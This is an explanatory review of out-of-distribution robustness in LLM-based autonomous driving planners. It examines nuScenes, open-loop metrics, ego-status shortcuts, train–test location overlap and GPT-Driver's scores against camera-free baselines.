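# Out-of-distribution robustness of LLM-based driving planners beyond nuScenes

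## What nuScenes contains, how LLM-based planners work, and what counts as out-of-distribution

An LLM-based driving planner uses a large language model (LLM), or a vision-language model (VLM) that reads images as well as text, to decide how a car should move. It usually outputs a trajectory, which is a series of planned positions for the car over the next 3 to 6 seconds, spaced half a second or less apart. Researchers developed and scored many of these planners on nuScenes, a public dataset of about five and a half hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They often also claim that training on web text and images gives a model enough knowledge of the world to handle situations that its driving data never contained.

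A scene is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a planner if it differs from that planner's training data in a way that matters for driving, so the same street can be familiar to one planner and OOD for another. The long tail is the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A few hours of recorded driving can provide very little evidence about OOD scenes or the long tail.

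### The dataset and how it came to score planners

The *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The company nuTonomy recorded them in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. It used two Renault Zoe electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Annotators labeled two frames per second, drawing a three-dimensional box around each object from 23 classes. The roughly 40,000 annotated frames contain an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians each. Rain appears in 19.4% of the frames, and 11.6% were recorded at night.

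nuScenes was built for perception, and Caesar and colleagues list detection, tracking, prediction and localization as tasks it supports, but not planning. Later researchers scored planners on it anyway, because the recordings include the path the human driver took. *EgoFSD* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) follows what became the usual setup, though its planner has no language model. The planner receives camera images, a command such as "turn left", and the ego status, which is the measured speed, acceleration and turning rate of the ego vehicle (the car the planner controls). It outputs the car's planned positions for the next 3 seconds. These are scored on L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned positions and the ones the human driver reached, and on the rate at which the plans collide with surrounding road users.

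Scoring of this kind is an open-loop test, because the plan never changes what happens next. A planner can steer towards the kerb, be scored as a metre or two off, and start the next frame from wherever the human driver was. In a closed-loop test the planner drives in a simulator, so if it steers towards the kerb, it has to continue from there. NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes that many recent planners use, falls between the two. It moves the car along the planned trajectory for a few seconds while the other traffic follows the recording, and it combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort into a single score called PDMS.

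### Why rare events are missing

The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes last 20 seconds each, or about 5.6 hours in total. If an event happens at random, on average once in 100 hours of driving, the chance that it appears at least once in 5.6 hours is 1 − e^(−5.6/100), or about 5%. For an event that happens once in 1,000 hours, the chance is about 0.6%. The common split has 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation. Researchers compute scores on the validation scenes, which last 50 minutes in total, so the chance that they include the once-in-100-hours event is about 0.8%.

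A short dataset can miss most of the long tail of rare hazards, even if drivers meet such hazards often. Suppose there are 200 kinds of hazard, each occurring on average once in 100 hours of driving. A driver would then meet one every half hour on average, but a random 5.6 hours would contain only about 11 of the 200 kinds, mostly as a single example.

However, Caesar and colleagues picked scenes they found interesting, including ones with construction sites, ambulances, animals and jaywalkers, rather than sampling at random from their 15 hours of logs (242 km at an average of 16 km/h). The true odds are therefore better than 5% for the kinds of event they were looking for. If they had kept every instance in those 15 hours, the chance for the once-in-100-hours event would rise to 14%, and perhaps higher, because they had also chosen the 15 hours by hand from a larger collection. The object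 classes are still severely imbalanced, with one annotation of the rarest class for every 10,000 of the most common. Interesting scenes also do not always involve interesting driving, and the ego vehicle goes straight ahead for most of nuScenes.

More hours would slowly fix that shortage, but they would do much less about a second one, which comes from the drivers. Careful drivers seldom drift out of their lane, reach a bend too fast or end up a car's length from a stopped lorry at speed, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from these situations. *Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with VAD, an end-to-end planner without a language model. VAD planned a sensible path from the centre line, but not after the ego vehicle was shifted half a metre to the right. Half a metre is an ordinary deviation, though this is a single picture and doesn't provide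 a failure rate.

### Four ways to get a trajectory out of a language model

LLM-based planners differ in how much of the driving the language model does and in where information about an unfamiliar situation can be lost between the sensors and the vehicle's controls.

*GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, as a planner that receives text but no images. A separate perception system detects the objects around the car and predicts their movement, and a program writes the results into the prompt, for instance that an animal at (−1.93, 7.00) is moving to (−2.31, 10.89). The prompt also gives the car's speed and acceleration, its positions over the last 2 seconds, and a goal such as "right". The model replies with the objects that matter, a manoeuvre in words, and six pairs of coordinates that cover 3 seconds. It writes a coordinate such as 23.17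 in three pieces, "23", "." and "17", so it generates the whole metres before the centimetres.

Prompting alone did not produce workable trajectories, so Mao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ones. They also needed examples of reasoning, which they generated with a program that extends the car's current motion forward and lists any objects overlapping that path as critical. The "thoughts" that the model learns to write are therefore the output of a geometric check. The text interface also limits the planner in unusual situations. If the perception system misses an object or has no class name for it, the language model receives no description of it and can't apply what it knows about, for example, mattresses or escaped horses.

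Later planners read the camera images directly. A VLM extended to output a trajectory or control commands is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. It takes four successive frames from each of three forward-facing cameras, together with a navigation instruction and the ego status. Zhou and colleagues grouped short pieces of vehicle motion into 2,048 typical moves, each a small change in position and heading, and added a token for each to the model's vocabulary. The model plans by predicting one move at a time, and a lookup table turns the sequence into a trajectory. Sometimes the model first writes a reasoning trace, a text about the scene and the intended action, but it can skip that step in simple scenes.

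Free-form coordinates can describe motion that no car could perform, and the tokens solve this problem. But the codebook covers what Zhou and colleagues call "the majority of vehicle movement patterns", and an emergency swerve is likely to fall outside that majority. The reasoning traces also warrant some caution, because a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote them with the human driver's actual action as a hint, so they explain a decision the driver had already made.

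A third design leaves the trajectory to a separate generator. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first trains an 8-billion-parameter VLM on 3.1 million questions and answers about driving. It then freezes the VLM and passes its internal representation of the scene to a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a smooth path. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the VLM similarly hands over to a second network. The VLM writes a reasoning trace and a coarse trajectory in tokens, and the second network converts these into 64 points a tenth of a second apart. This network works with acceleration and curvature, from which a simple model of vehicle motion computes the positions, so a car can follow the result. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA trained the system to keep its reasoning and trajectory consistent because the architecture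 does not guarantee this, and the VLM can describe a hazard while the second network plans a path through it.

In the least ambitious designs, the language model only chooses the manoeuvre, and conventional software does the steering and braking. In *DiLu* (2023), the model chooses from five actions, which cover accelerating, holding speed, slowing down and changing lane. In one example from the paper, it compares its own speed with that of the car in front, judges the gap safe and accelerates. Zhou and colleagues object that researchers cannot train such a system as a whole, because choosing a manoeuvre splits it into two parts. The short list of actions also leaves out some that may be needed in rare situations, such as mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through.

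### The case for web pretraining

The argument for all four designs starts from the shortage described above. Mao and colleagues write that earlier planners, both rule-based and learned, lack "the common sense reasoning ability innate to human drivers", which limits them in long-tail scenarios. Li and colleagues credit VLMs with "strong generalization abilities along with rich world knowledge" from training on internet data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAs as more generalizable than planners that map images straight to actions. The reasoning is that a sofa on a motorway is rare in driving logs, but sofas, motorways and accounts of people braking for obstacles are plentiful on the web, so a model that has learned from these should need only a little driving data to connect them.

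*Alpamayo-R1* argues that imitation from recordings is brittle in the long tail because examples there are sparse, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can consider alternatives before committing to one and use more computation on hard scenes.

It is a good argument, and I find no step of it absurd.

The last of these, the step from knowing to driving, is the doubtful one. Li and colleagues concede that internet images and captions cover driving poorly, and that there is a wide gap between language and the continuous motion of a car. *AutoMoT* (2026) found that pretrained VLMs already understand driving scenes well when suitably prompted, but that fine-tuning "remains essential for action-level tasks". If so, a planner can draw on web data to describe a rare scene, but it still has to learn how to respond from driving data, where rare scenes are missing.

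Some of the results in *ReCogDrive* fit this reading. A pretrained VLM fine-tuned only on NAVSIM trajectories reached a PDMS of 83.3, against 83.4 for UniAD, an older planner with no language model. Training the VLM on driving questions raised the score to 86.2, adding the diffusion planner raised it to 86.8, and reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator, with PDMS as the reward) raised it to 89.6. Web knowledge alone gave no advantage over UniAD. But NAVSIM scenes are mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how much that knowledge helps in rare ones.

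### What imitation teaches

The planner learns from driving data mainly through imitation learning. It is given the car's sensor recordings and predicts what the human driver did next, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and what the driver actually did. This can go wrong in three ways, and using a larger language model does not eliminate any of them.

Errors compound when a planner drives in a closed loop. Suppose it makes 120 decisions in a one-minute drive, two per second, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a slip from which it cannot recover. An open-loop test resets the car after every decision, so it records 0.12 bad decisions on average. In a closed loop, every decision after the first slip is made in a state absent from the training data, and on average this affects about 7 of the 120 decisions. For small error rates, the number of bad decisions in the open-loop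 test grows in proportion to the length of the drive, while the number of closed-loop decisions made after a slip grows with the square of the length. Real planners do recover from some slips, so this is the pessimistic case, but it explains how a planner can perform very well on recorded drives and still drive off the road.

A planner can also learn the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A brake light there comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts braking very well on recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing prompts it to start. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing the learner its previous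 action. They also reprint driving results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where a planner that saw its own past path matched held-out human driving better than one that did not, but needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The spread is wide, at ±5.72 for the larger collision figure, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their size.

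*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis and attributes many such failures to feedback, in which the planner's earlier actions shape its later inputs and those inputs drift away from the recordings. A truly hidden cause would persist even with unlimited data, so the two problems need different remedies. On either account, information about the car's own recent motion can improve the score on recordings while making the driving worse. LLM-based planners receive this information. GPT-Driver gets the last 2 seconds of the car's path, and AutoVLA gets the car's speed, acceleration and past actions.

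Finally, imitation tends to average the recorded drivers' choices. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average error goes through the middle. Li and colleagues show a version of this at a rare intersection turn, which is why they add reinforcement learning. Generators that can represent several distinct paths reduce the problem, but they still need examples of the right one.

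### Kinds of shift

"Unfamiliar" covers several quite different changes, and a planner may handle one and fail at another.

| What differs from the training data | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Snow, glare or darkness on an otherwise ordinary street |
| Objects | A fallen load, or an animal the data lacks |
| Layout | A roundabout, for a planner trained on right-angled junctions |
| Required behaviour | Braking hard for a pedestrian standing in the lane |
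| Place and traffic rules | Traffic on the other side of the road, foreign signs |
| Sensors | Different cameras, mounting positions or frame rates |
| The car's own state | Half a metre off the lane centre, or too fast for the bend |

A move to a new city usually combines several of these changes, because the layout, the rules and the look of the street all differ. The distinctions matter because web pretraining is clearly relevant to some rows and hardly relevant to others. Photographs of snow and strange animals are easy to find online, but web data contains no information about a planner's left camera now sitting 20 centimetres lower. The required behaviour row is harder to judge, because every object in the scene can be familiar even when the correct response is rare.

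The sensor differences in the table also make nuScenes itself OOD for a planner trained elsewhere. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six current driving models, four of them VLAs, and avoided nuScenes scenes for this reason. The tested versions of AutoVLA and ReCogDrive had trained on NAVSIM, and the Alpamayo models mainly on NVIDIA's own multi-camera recordings. If one of these models had hit a pedestrian in a nuScenes scene, it would have been unclear whether the pedestrian or the unfamiliar camera caused the failure. Even NAVSIM images were a strong shift for the Alpamayo models, which received only the three front-facing camera views, with frames 0.5 seconds apart instead of the usual 0.1. A poor nuScenes score is therefore weak evidence about how a planner trained elsewhere handles rare events. If the planner was trained on nuScenes, a good score is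 also weak evidence about its performance on anything OOD.

### An early test: CARNOVEL

Researchers had run into this before language models were used in driving. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues noted that the CARLA Challenge, a closed-loop benchmark in the open-source simulator CARLA, let planners train on the scenarios used to test them. Two leading methods had almost 100% success on it. For their own test, CARNOVEL, they trained planners in one simulated town and tested them in places with hills, oddly angled turns and roundabouts, none of which the training town had.

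Filos and colleagues say the same two methods' success rates fell to almost 0% on roundabouts, although their results table gives 8% and 20%. Accurate perception was evidently not enough, since a version of the weaker method that read the simulator's true state succeeded on 0% of roundabouts and 5% of hills. Filos and colleagues' own method trained several copies of an imitation model and rated each plan by the lowest score any copy gave it, so disagreement between copies counted against a plan. This raised success to 42% on roundabouts and 87% on the odd turns, still well short of the near-perfect scores on the familiar benchmark.

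They also ran their method on nuScenes in open loop, where it beat the existing methods in both Boston and Singapore. But they had no control over how the organisers had divided the scenes, and they wrote that they could not guarantee any distribution shift between training and test. They had to use the simulator to study performance under distribution shift.

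## A planner without cameras that matches the best nuScenes scores

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu, 2023) describes AD-MLP, a planner trained for nuScenes that receives no camera images, lidar data or list of nearby objects. It is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, and its input is 21 numbers. Twelve are the car's positions and headings in four past frames, six are its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Two layers of 512 units convert these into the car's next six positions and headings. The network has about 283,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth of AutoVLA's 3 billion.

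AD-MLP's average L2 error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not work on a real road, and concluded that the usual nuScenes scores may not show which planner is better.

### L2 error and collision rate

L2 error is the distance from a planned position to the human driver's, √((x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)²). A plan has six positions, half a second apart. Researchers report the error at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the mean of those three figures.

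Unfortunately, "the error at 2 seconds" has two meanings. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which presents a planner called UAD, sets them out. UniAD's code takes the error at the 2-second point alone. The code for VAD, and for an earlier planner called ST-P3, averages the errors at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. Suppose a plan is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 m at its six points:

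| Convention | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the time point | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 1.20 m | 0.67 m |
| Error averaged up to the time point | 0.15 m | 0.33 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m |

The second, more lenient convention lowers UniAD's score from 1.03 m to 0.69 m without any change to the plan. Zhai and colleagues compare AD-MLP's 0.29 m under the lenient convention with UniAD's 1.03 m under the strict one, so AD-MLP's lead over UniAD is smaller than it looks. VAD's 0.37 m uses the same convention as AD-MLP's score.

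The collision rate comes from placing a box the size of the car at each planned position and checking whether it overlaps a vehicle or pedestrian. AD-MLP did slightly worse than VAD, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. They also found that the commonly used evaluation code draws the scene on a grid of half-metre cells, so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' paths register as collisions.

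In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Nanjing University and NVIDIA found more faults in the older code. It counts a plan that hits a car at one of its six points as a sixth of a collision, and it keeps the ego car's box pointing in its original direction while the car turns. They counted any overlap as a full collision, estimated the heading from the path and reduced the grid cells to 10 cm. VAD's collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.33%, while its L2 error stayed the same.

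They also introduced the curb collision rate, the share of plans that cross a road boundary on the map. A plan that mounts an empty pavement doesn't count as a collision under the ordinary collision rate, and its L2 error is only half a metre if it stays that far from the human driver's path.

### Ego-MLP, and what the cameras add

Li and colleagues considered it unfair that AD-MLP used the car's past positions, because a human driver had produced them and they might leak information about the answer. Their Ego-MLP drops these positions and keeps only the velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and command. They compared it with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed, and with UniAD and VAD, each with and without ego status. They also built BEV-Planner, a simple planner that converts camera images into a bird's-eye view and uses it to predict a trajectory. It trains only on human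 trajectories, with no labelled objects or maps.

| Planner | Ego status | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no camera) | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| BEV-Planner | No | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
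| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

On L2 error, Ego-MLP matches the best camera-based planner, and even the rule that never turns or brakes beats UniAD and VAD when they use only images. Some planners that seemed to work without ego status, including the standard versions of UniAD and VAD, were receiving it in the stage that builds the bird's-eye view. Li and colleagues found that nobody had accounted for this. Removing ego status from that stage raised UniAD's error from 0.66 to 1.03 m and VAD's from 0.72 to 1.25 m.

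The main reason for these results is that nuScenes consists mostly of driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. Li and colleagues put the share at 73.9%. It is higher in the validation scenes, where the UAD paper counts 5,309 of 6,019 samples (88%) with the command "go straight", 301 with "turn left" and 409 with "turn right". By the usual definition, the command is "straight" unless the car moves more than 2 m sideways in the next 3 seconds, so gentle bends also count as straight. The command therefore comes from the path the planner is supposed to predict. Adding it to AD-MLP's inputs cut the error from 0.35 to 0.29 m.

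Turns are so rare that errors on them hardly affect the average. UniAD's error is 0.98 m on straight samples, 1.48 m on left turns and 1.27 m on right turns. Halving the error on every turn would reduce the overall error by about 8%, the same improvement as reducing the error on straight driving by 9%.

Ranking the eight planners by curb collision rate changes the order considerably. UniAD without ego status is second worst on L2 error but second best on curb collisions. Ego-MLP falls behind both UniAD versions and the full VAD, and BEV-Planner, which never trained on maps, does worse than everything except the straight-on rule. Li and colleagues then added map prediction to BEV-Planner's training, which cut its curb collision rate from 4.26% to 2.60% and its collision rate on turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. But both standard scores got worse, because the planner did worse on the straight stretches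 that dominate the data. Its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m and its overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%.

Optimising one score can also worsen another. UniAD has an optional final step that adjusts the plan to steer away from other road users. This step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new curb measure has weaknesses too, because cars can legitimately cross some of the mapped boundaries and a stationary car hits no curb.

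### Blank images and false speeds

A good score without cameras doesn't prove that camera-based planners ignore their cameras. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing every image given to the full VAD model with a blank one after training. Its object detection and mapping scores fell to zero, as expected, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, the same as UniAD's error with working cameras and ego status. The images still helped somewhat, since without them the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and the curb collision rate from 2.47% to 3.71%.

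They then left the images unchanged and altered the speed input. The L2 error was 3.19 m at half the true speed, 3.20 m at one and a half times the true speed, and 6.16 m with the speed set to zero. It grew almost in proportion to the error in the speed input, as one would expect if the length of the plan simply scales with that input. With the speed set to 100 m/s, the average error was 208 m.

The weak response to losing all the images is more worrying than the large response to a false speed reading, since any sensible planner uses its speed. The weak response disappears when the model is trained without ego status. A VAD model trained this way went from 1.25 to 4.33 m when the images were blank, and its curb collision rate on turns roughly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%. (The paper's table swaps the labels for turns and straight driving, but its text and the overall averages fit only this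 reading.) The architecture can therefore learn to use images for planning, but it needs them much less when ego status is available.

None of these planners contains a language model, but Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found the same shortcut in planners that do, in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger version of the model AutoVLA builds on, on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a driving dataset larger than nuScenes. In a 3-second open-loop test, a version that received images and wrote out its reasoning before planning scored 92.56 out of 100. A version trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92. A third version, which kept the images, reasoning and navigation goal but lost its ego status and past positions, scored 57.70.

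When Song and colleagues gave the first version images from a different, contradictory scene, its score only dropped to 92.36. They also tested a version with extra reinforcement learning by adding a sideways velocity, a tenth of the car's speed, to its text input. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 m on average, about twice as far as that velocity would have carried the car. Fine-tuning alone does not explain this, because the endpoint also moved by 2.55 m with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested without any driving training. Many LLM-based planners, including GPT-Driver, receive this kind of input.

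### Why a good score can hide failure in unfamiliar scenes

A planner that extrapolates its own motion produces the same plan whether the road ahead is empty or has a pedestrian, a mattress or a horse on it. Even a recording of an emergency stop barely exposes this.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and a pedestrian is standing in the lane 15 m ahead. The human driver brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 2.5 seconds and 12.5 m. A planner that assumes the current speed and acceleration will continue plans to travel 30 m in the next 3 seconds, which would hit the pedestrian. Half a second later, the test resets the car to the human driver's position, and the inputs now include a speed of 8 m/s and strong braking. The planner now predicts the stop perfectly, because its inputs reflect the human's reaction.

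The errors occur only in the frames up to the start of braking. Averaged over the 5,119 validation samples that Li and colleagues used, this failure adds about 1.6 mm to the L2 error. Ten such failures in the 150 validation scenes would add 1.6 cm, less than the 2 cm gap between Ego-MLP and VAD. The event does appear in the collision rate, as about four samples, or 0.08%. On a real road, there is no human driver whose braking would change the planner's inputs, so the car reaches the pedestrian after 1.5 seconds, still at 10 m/s. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes the same problem, with a dashboard brake light in place of the speed reading.

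The shortcut can be mistaken for robustness. Li and colleagues applied artificial snow, fog, glare and rain to VAD's images. In the rain, the mapping score fell from 47.0 to 13.0 and the detection score from 45.5 to 29.1. But the L2 error rose by at most 8 cm in any of the four conditions, and the collision rate fell slightly in all of them. Anyone who judged OOD robustness by L2 error and collision rate would conclude that VAD handles rain well, even though its plans mostly didn't depend on the camera images.

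### Streets the planner has already driven

Most nuScenes validation samples also come from places covered in training. The cars recorded about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, often driving the same streets, and the organisers split the training and validation data by time rather than place. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample.

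Lilja and colleagues studied online mapping, in which a model predicts lane lines, crossings and road edges from current sensor data. They retrained existing models on a new split of nuScenes whose training and test drives share almost no locations. The accuracy of MapTRv2, the best camera-based model among them on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. Another model had correctly drawn road edges that no camera could see, which it could only have learned from training drives through the same place. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its accuracy by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one, so nearly all the benefit came from memorising the streets more thoroughly.

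A planner could exploit this too, and Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found one that apparently does. They retrained SparseDrive, a camera-based planner without a language model, on a nuScenes split with separate training and validation locations. Its L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m, and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. The original and new splits have different validation scenes, so some of the increase may come from harder scenes.

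Their larger experiment avoids that problem. It uses NAVSIM, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues trained each planner once on the original training data and once on data from locations that don't overlap with the test scenes, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Without the overlap, three sensor-based planners scored between 3.4 and 6.1 PDMS points lower, while Ego-MLP, which can't recognise a street, scored 1.5 lower. DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, dropped 6.9 points in places that a drive in the original training data had passed, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

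Löwens and colleagues, however, removed all Pittsburgh drives from a planner's training data and found no drop on a version of NAVSIM that partly uses artificially re-rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other planners on ordinary recorded scenes and found a loss of about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The re-rendering may weaken the visual cues that reveal a location, but nobody has tested this yet.

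Because of the overlap, a nuScenes validation score mostly measures driving on known streets, so it can't support a claim about new streets in the same city, let alone new kinds of event. Error rises further with a larger shift, as *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) found with a SparseDrive model trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its L2 error was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, where traffic also drives on the other side of the road. An LLM-based planner fine-tuned on nuScenes images could also have memorised the streets, despite its web pretraining.

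### Whether open-loop tests are still useful

UAD's developers accept most of the criticism but don't think open-loop tests are meaningless. They argue that extrapolation does well because nuScenes contains so much straight driving, and that the scores still distinguish between planners where the driving is harder. For example, their training method for turns cut UAD's L2 error from 1.51 to 1.16 m on right turns, but only from 0.89 to 0.84 m on straight samples. They write that the main issue is "the distribution of the testing data and the metrics", and add that open-loop tests are fast, which speeds up research.

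NAVSIM provides good evidence for this. It also uses recordings, but its organisers filtered the scenes and chose a score that accounts for leaving the road. In tests by Poh and colleagues, Ego-MLP has a PDMS of 64.9, far below the sensor-based planners, which range from 80.7 to 93.1. Better scenes and a better score were enough to separate a planner without cameras from planners with them.

Closed-loop testing doesn't by itself expose a planner that ignores the cameras either. Song and colleagues ran their models in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation, with the other traffic following its recorded movements. The version without images scored 92.54, and the version with images and reasoning scored 92.38. A planner that can't react to its surroundings will pass both open-loop and closed-loop tests if nothing in the scene requires a reaction.

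However, the reply doesn't address whether a planner can recover from its own errors, which no choice of scenes can reveal because of the reset at every frame. Turns are also only mildly difficult, since they are common in any city and the command gives the planner advance notice of them, which it doesn't get for a pedestrian stepping into the road. And a planner's open-loop score can be a poor guide to its closed-loop driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the nuPlan benchmark, reports results for a planner trained only in Las Vegas. In other cities, its open-loop score fell by 53.8% and its closed-loop score by 35.1%, and the correlation between the two scores was weak. This result covers one planner in four cities, so it doesn't show how often the scores diverge.

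The reply is therefore right about the choice of scenes. A carefully chosen open-loop test can show that a planner fails to respond to a hazard, but it is much weaker evidence that a planner drives safely.

Researchers in the field have largely accepted this view. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that refine a planner after imitation learning, describes open-loop scores as "auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality". It puts the one-shot version of NAVSIM in the same category, because the planner plans once and gets no feedback.

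Papers still report nuScenes scores. A survey by Yang and colleagues lists L2 errors of 0.19 to 0.44 m for 12 recent planners built on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Added to this list, Ego-MLP would rank tenth of 13 at 0.35 m, ahead of AutoVLA at 0.40 m. AD-MLP would tie for third. These rankings are uncertain because the survey doesn't give the L2 convention behind each figure, and the choice of convention changed UniAD's score by 0.34 m, more than the 0.25 m between the best and worst planners on the list.

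## GPT-Driver on nuScenes and on the rare scenarios of interPlan

Researchers have tested versions of GPT-Driver, the text-only planner from 2023 that contains a language model, on both ordinary and rare scenes. On nuScenes, its scores came close to those of the best camera-based planner. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues then adapted it to interPlan, a closed-loop test with accident sites, jaywalkers and roadworks, in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). Their best version scored 22 out of 100 overall and zero on every type of scenario with an obstacle or a jaywalker.

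### A driving scene as text

Mao and colleagues wrote a two-part prompt for GPT-3.5. In the first part, which is the same for every scene, they tell the model that it is the brain of an autonomous vehicle and that the car is at (0, 0) with the y-axis pointing forward, and they instruct it to plan six positions half a second apart.

The second part of the prompt describes one moment. In the paper's example, an animal is 7 m ahead and 2 m to the left, an adult is walking close beside it, and a car is almost stationary 8.7 m to the left. Each object gets one line with its class, position and predicted later position, taken from UniAD's perception and prediction modules. The prompt then gives a forward speed of 1.46, an acceleration of −0.15, four past positions and the goal "right".

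According to the past positions, the car covered 1.61 m in one half-second and 1.46 m in the next, a difference of −0.15 m. The speed in the prompt is therefore evidently in metres per half-second step (1.46 is about 2.9 m/s). On a straight road, the model can get the first waypoint nearly right by copying the speed into the y-coordinate.

The expected reply names the animal and the adult, notes that both will be inside the car's safety zone after one second, and gives the manoeuvre as a right turn at constant speed. It ends with six waypoints, the first 1.14 m ahead of the car and 0.11 m to the right, and the last 5.58 m ahead and 5.49 m to the right. The distances between successive waypoints imply that the speed rises from 2.3 to 3.7 m/s, although the stated manoeuvre has a constant speed.

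Mao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such replies through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The training loss is the usual one for language models:

L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th token of the correct reply. Earlier planners mostly minimised the distance between planned and recorded positions, but this loss does not include distance. If the correct token is "23", the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "23", not on whether the remaining probability went to "24" or "70". Mao and colleagues argue that this suits the task, because a distance loss has to cover values from 0 to over 50 m and becomes imprecise for the larger ones.

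GPT-Driver also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, using solved examples in the prompt, which had room for at most five. Five examples were not enough for the model to turn whatever it had learned about driving from the web into usable coordinates. The mean L2 error was 3.17 m, compared with 0.84 m after fine-tuning, and the collision rate was 5.30%, compared with 0.44%.

### The nuScenes scores

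In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-Driver's nuScenes setup to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of prompts and replies. The table compares both planners with VAD and with Ego-MLP, the camera-free planner from the previous section. All four rows use the lenient L2 convention.

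| Planner | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mean L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Driver (GPT-3.5) | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 0.70 m | 0.44 m |
| VAD | 0.17 m | 0.34 m | 0.60 m | 0.37 m |
| Ego-MLP (no camera) | 0.15 m | 0.32 m | 0.59 m | 0.35 m |
| Qwen3-8B in GPT-Driver's setup | 0.15 m | 0.32 m | 0.60 m | 0.36 m |

GPT-Driver's error is a third larger than Ego-MLP's at 1 second and 19% larger at 3 seconds, although GPT-Driver also receives a list of surrounding objects and the car's past path. The much newer Qwen3 model only matches Ego-MLP. Having the objects in its prompt brings no visible gain on this measure, though the tie doesn't prove that Qwen3 ignores them.

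Afsharrad and colleagues mainly aimed to compress the planner. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the large one, and its mean error was only slightly higher, at 0.37 m. In a turn they show as an example, however, the small model drove nearly straight and was off by 3.09 m on average.

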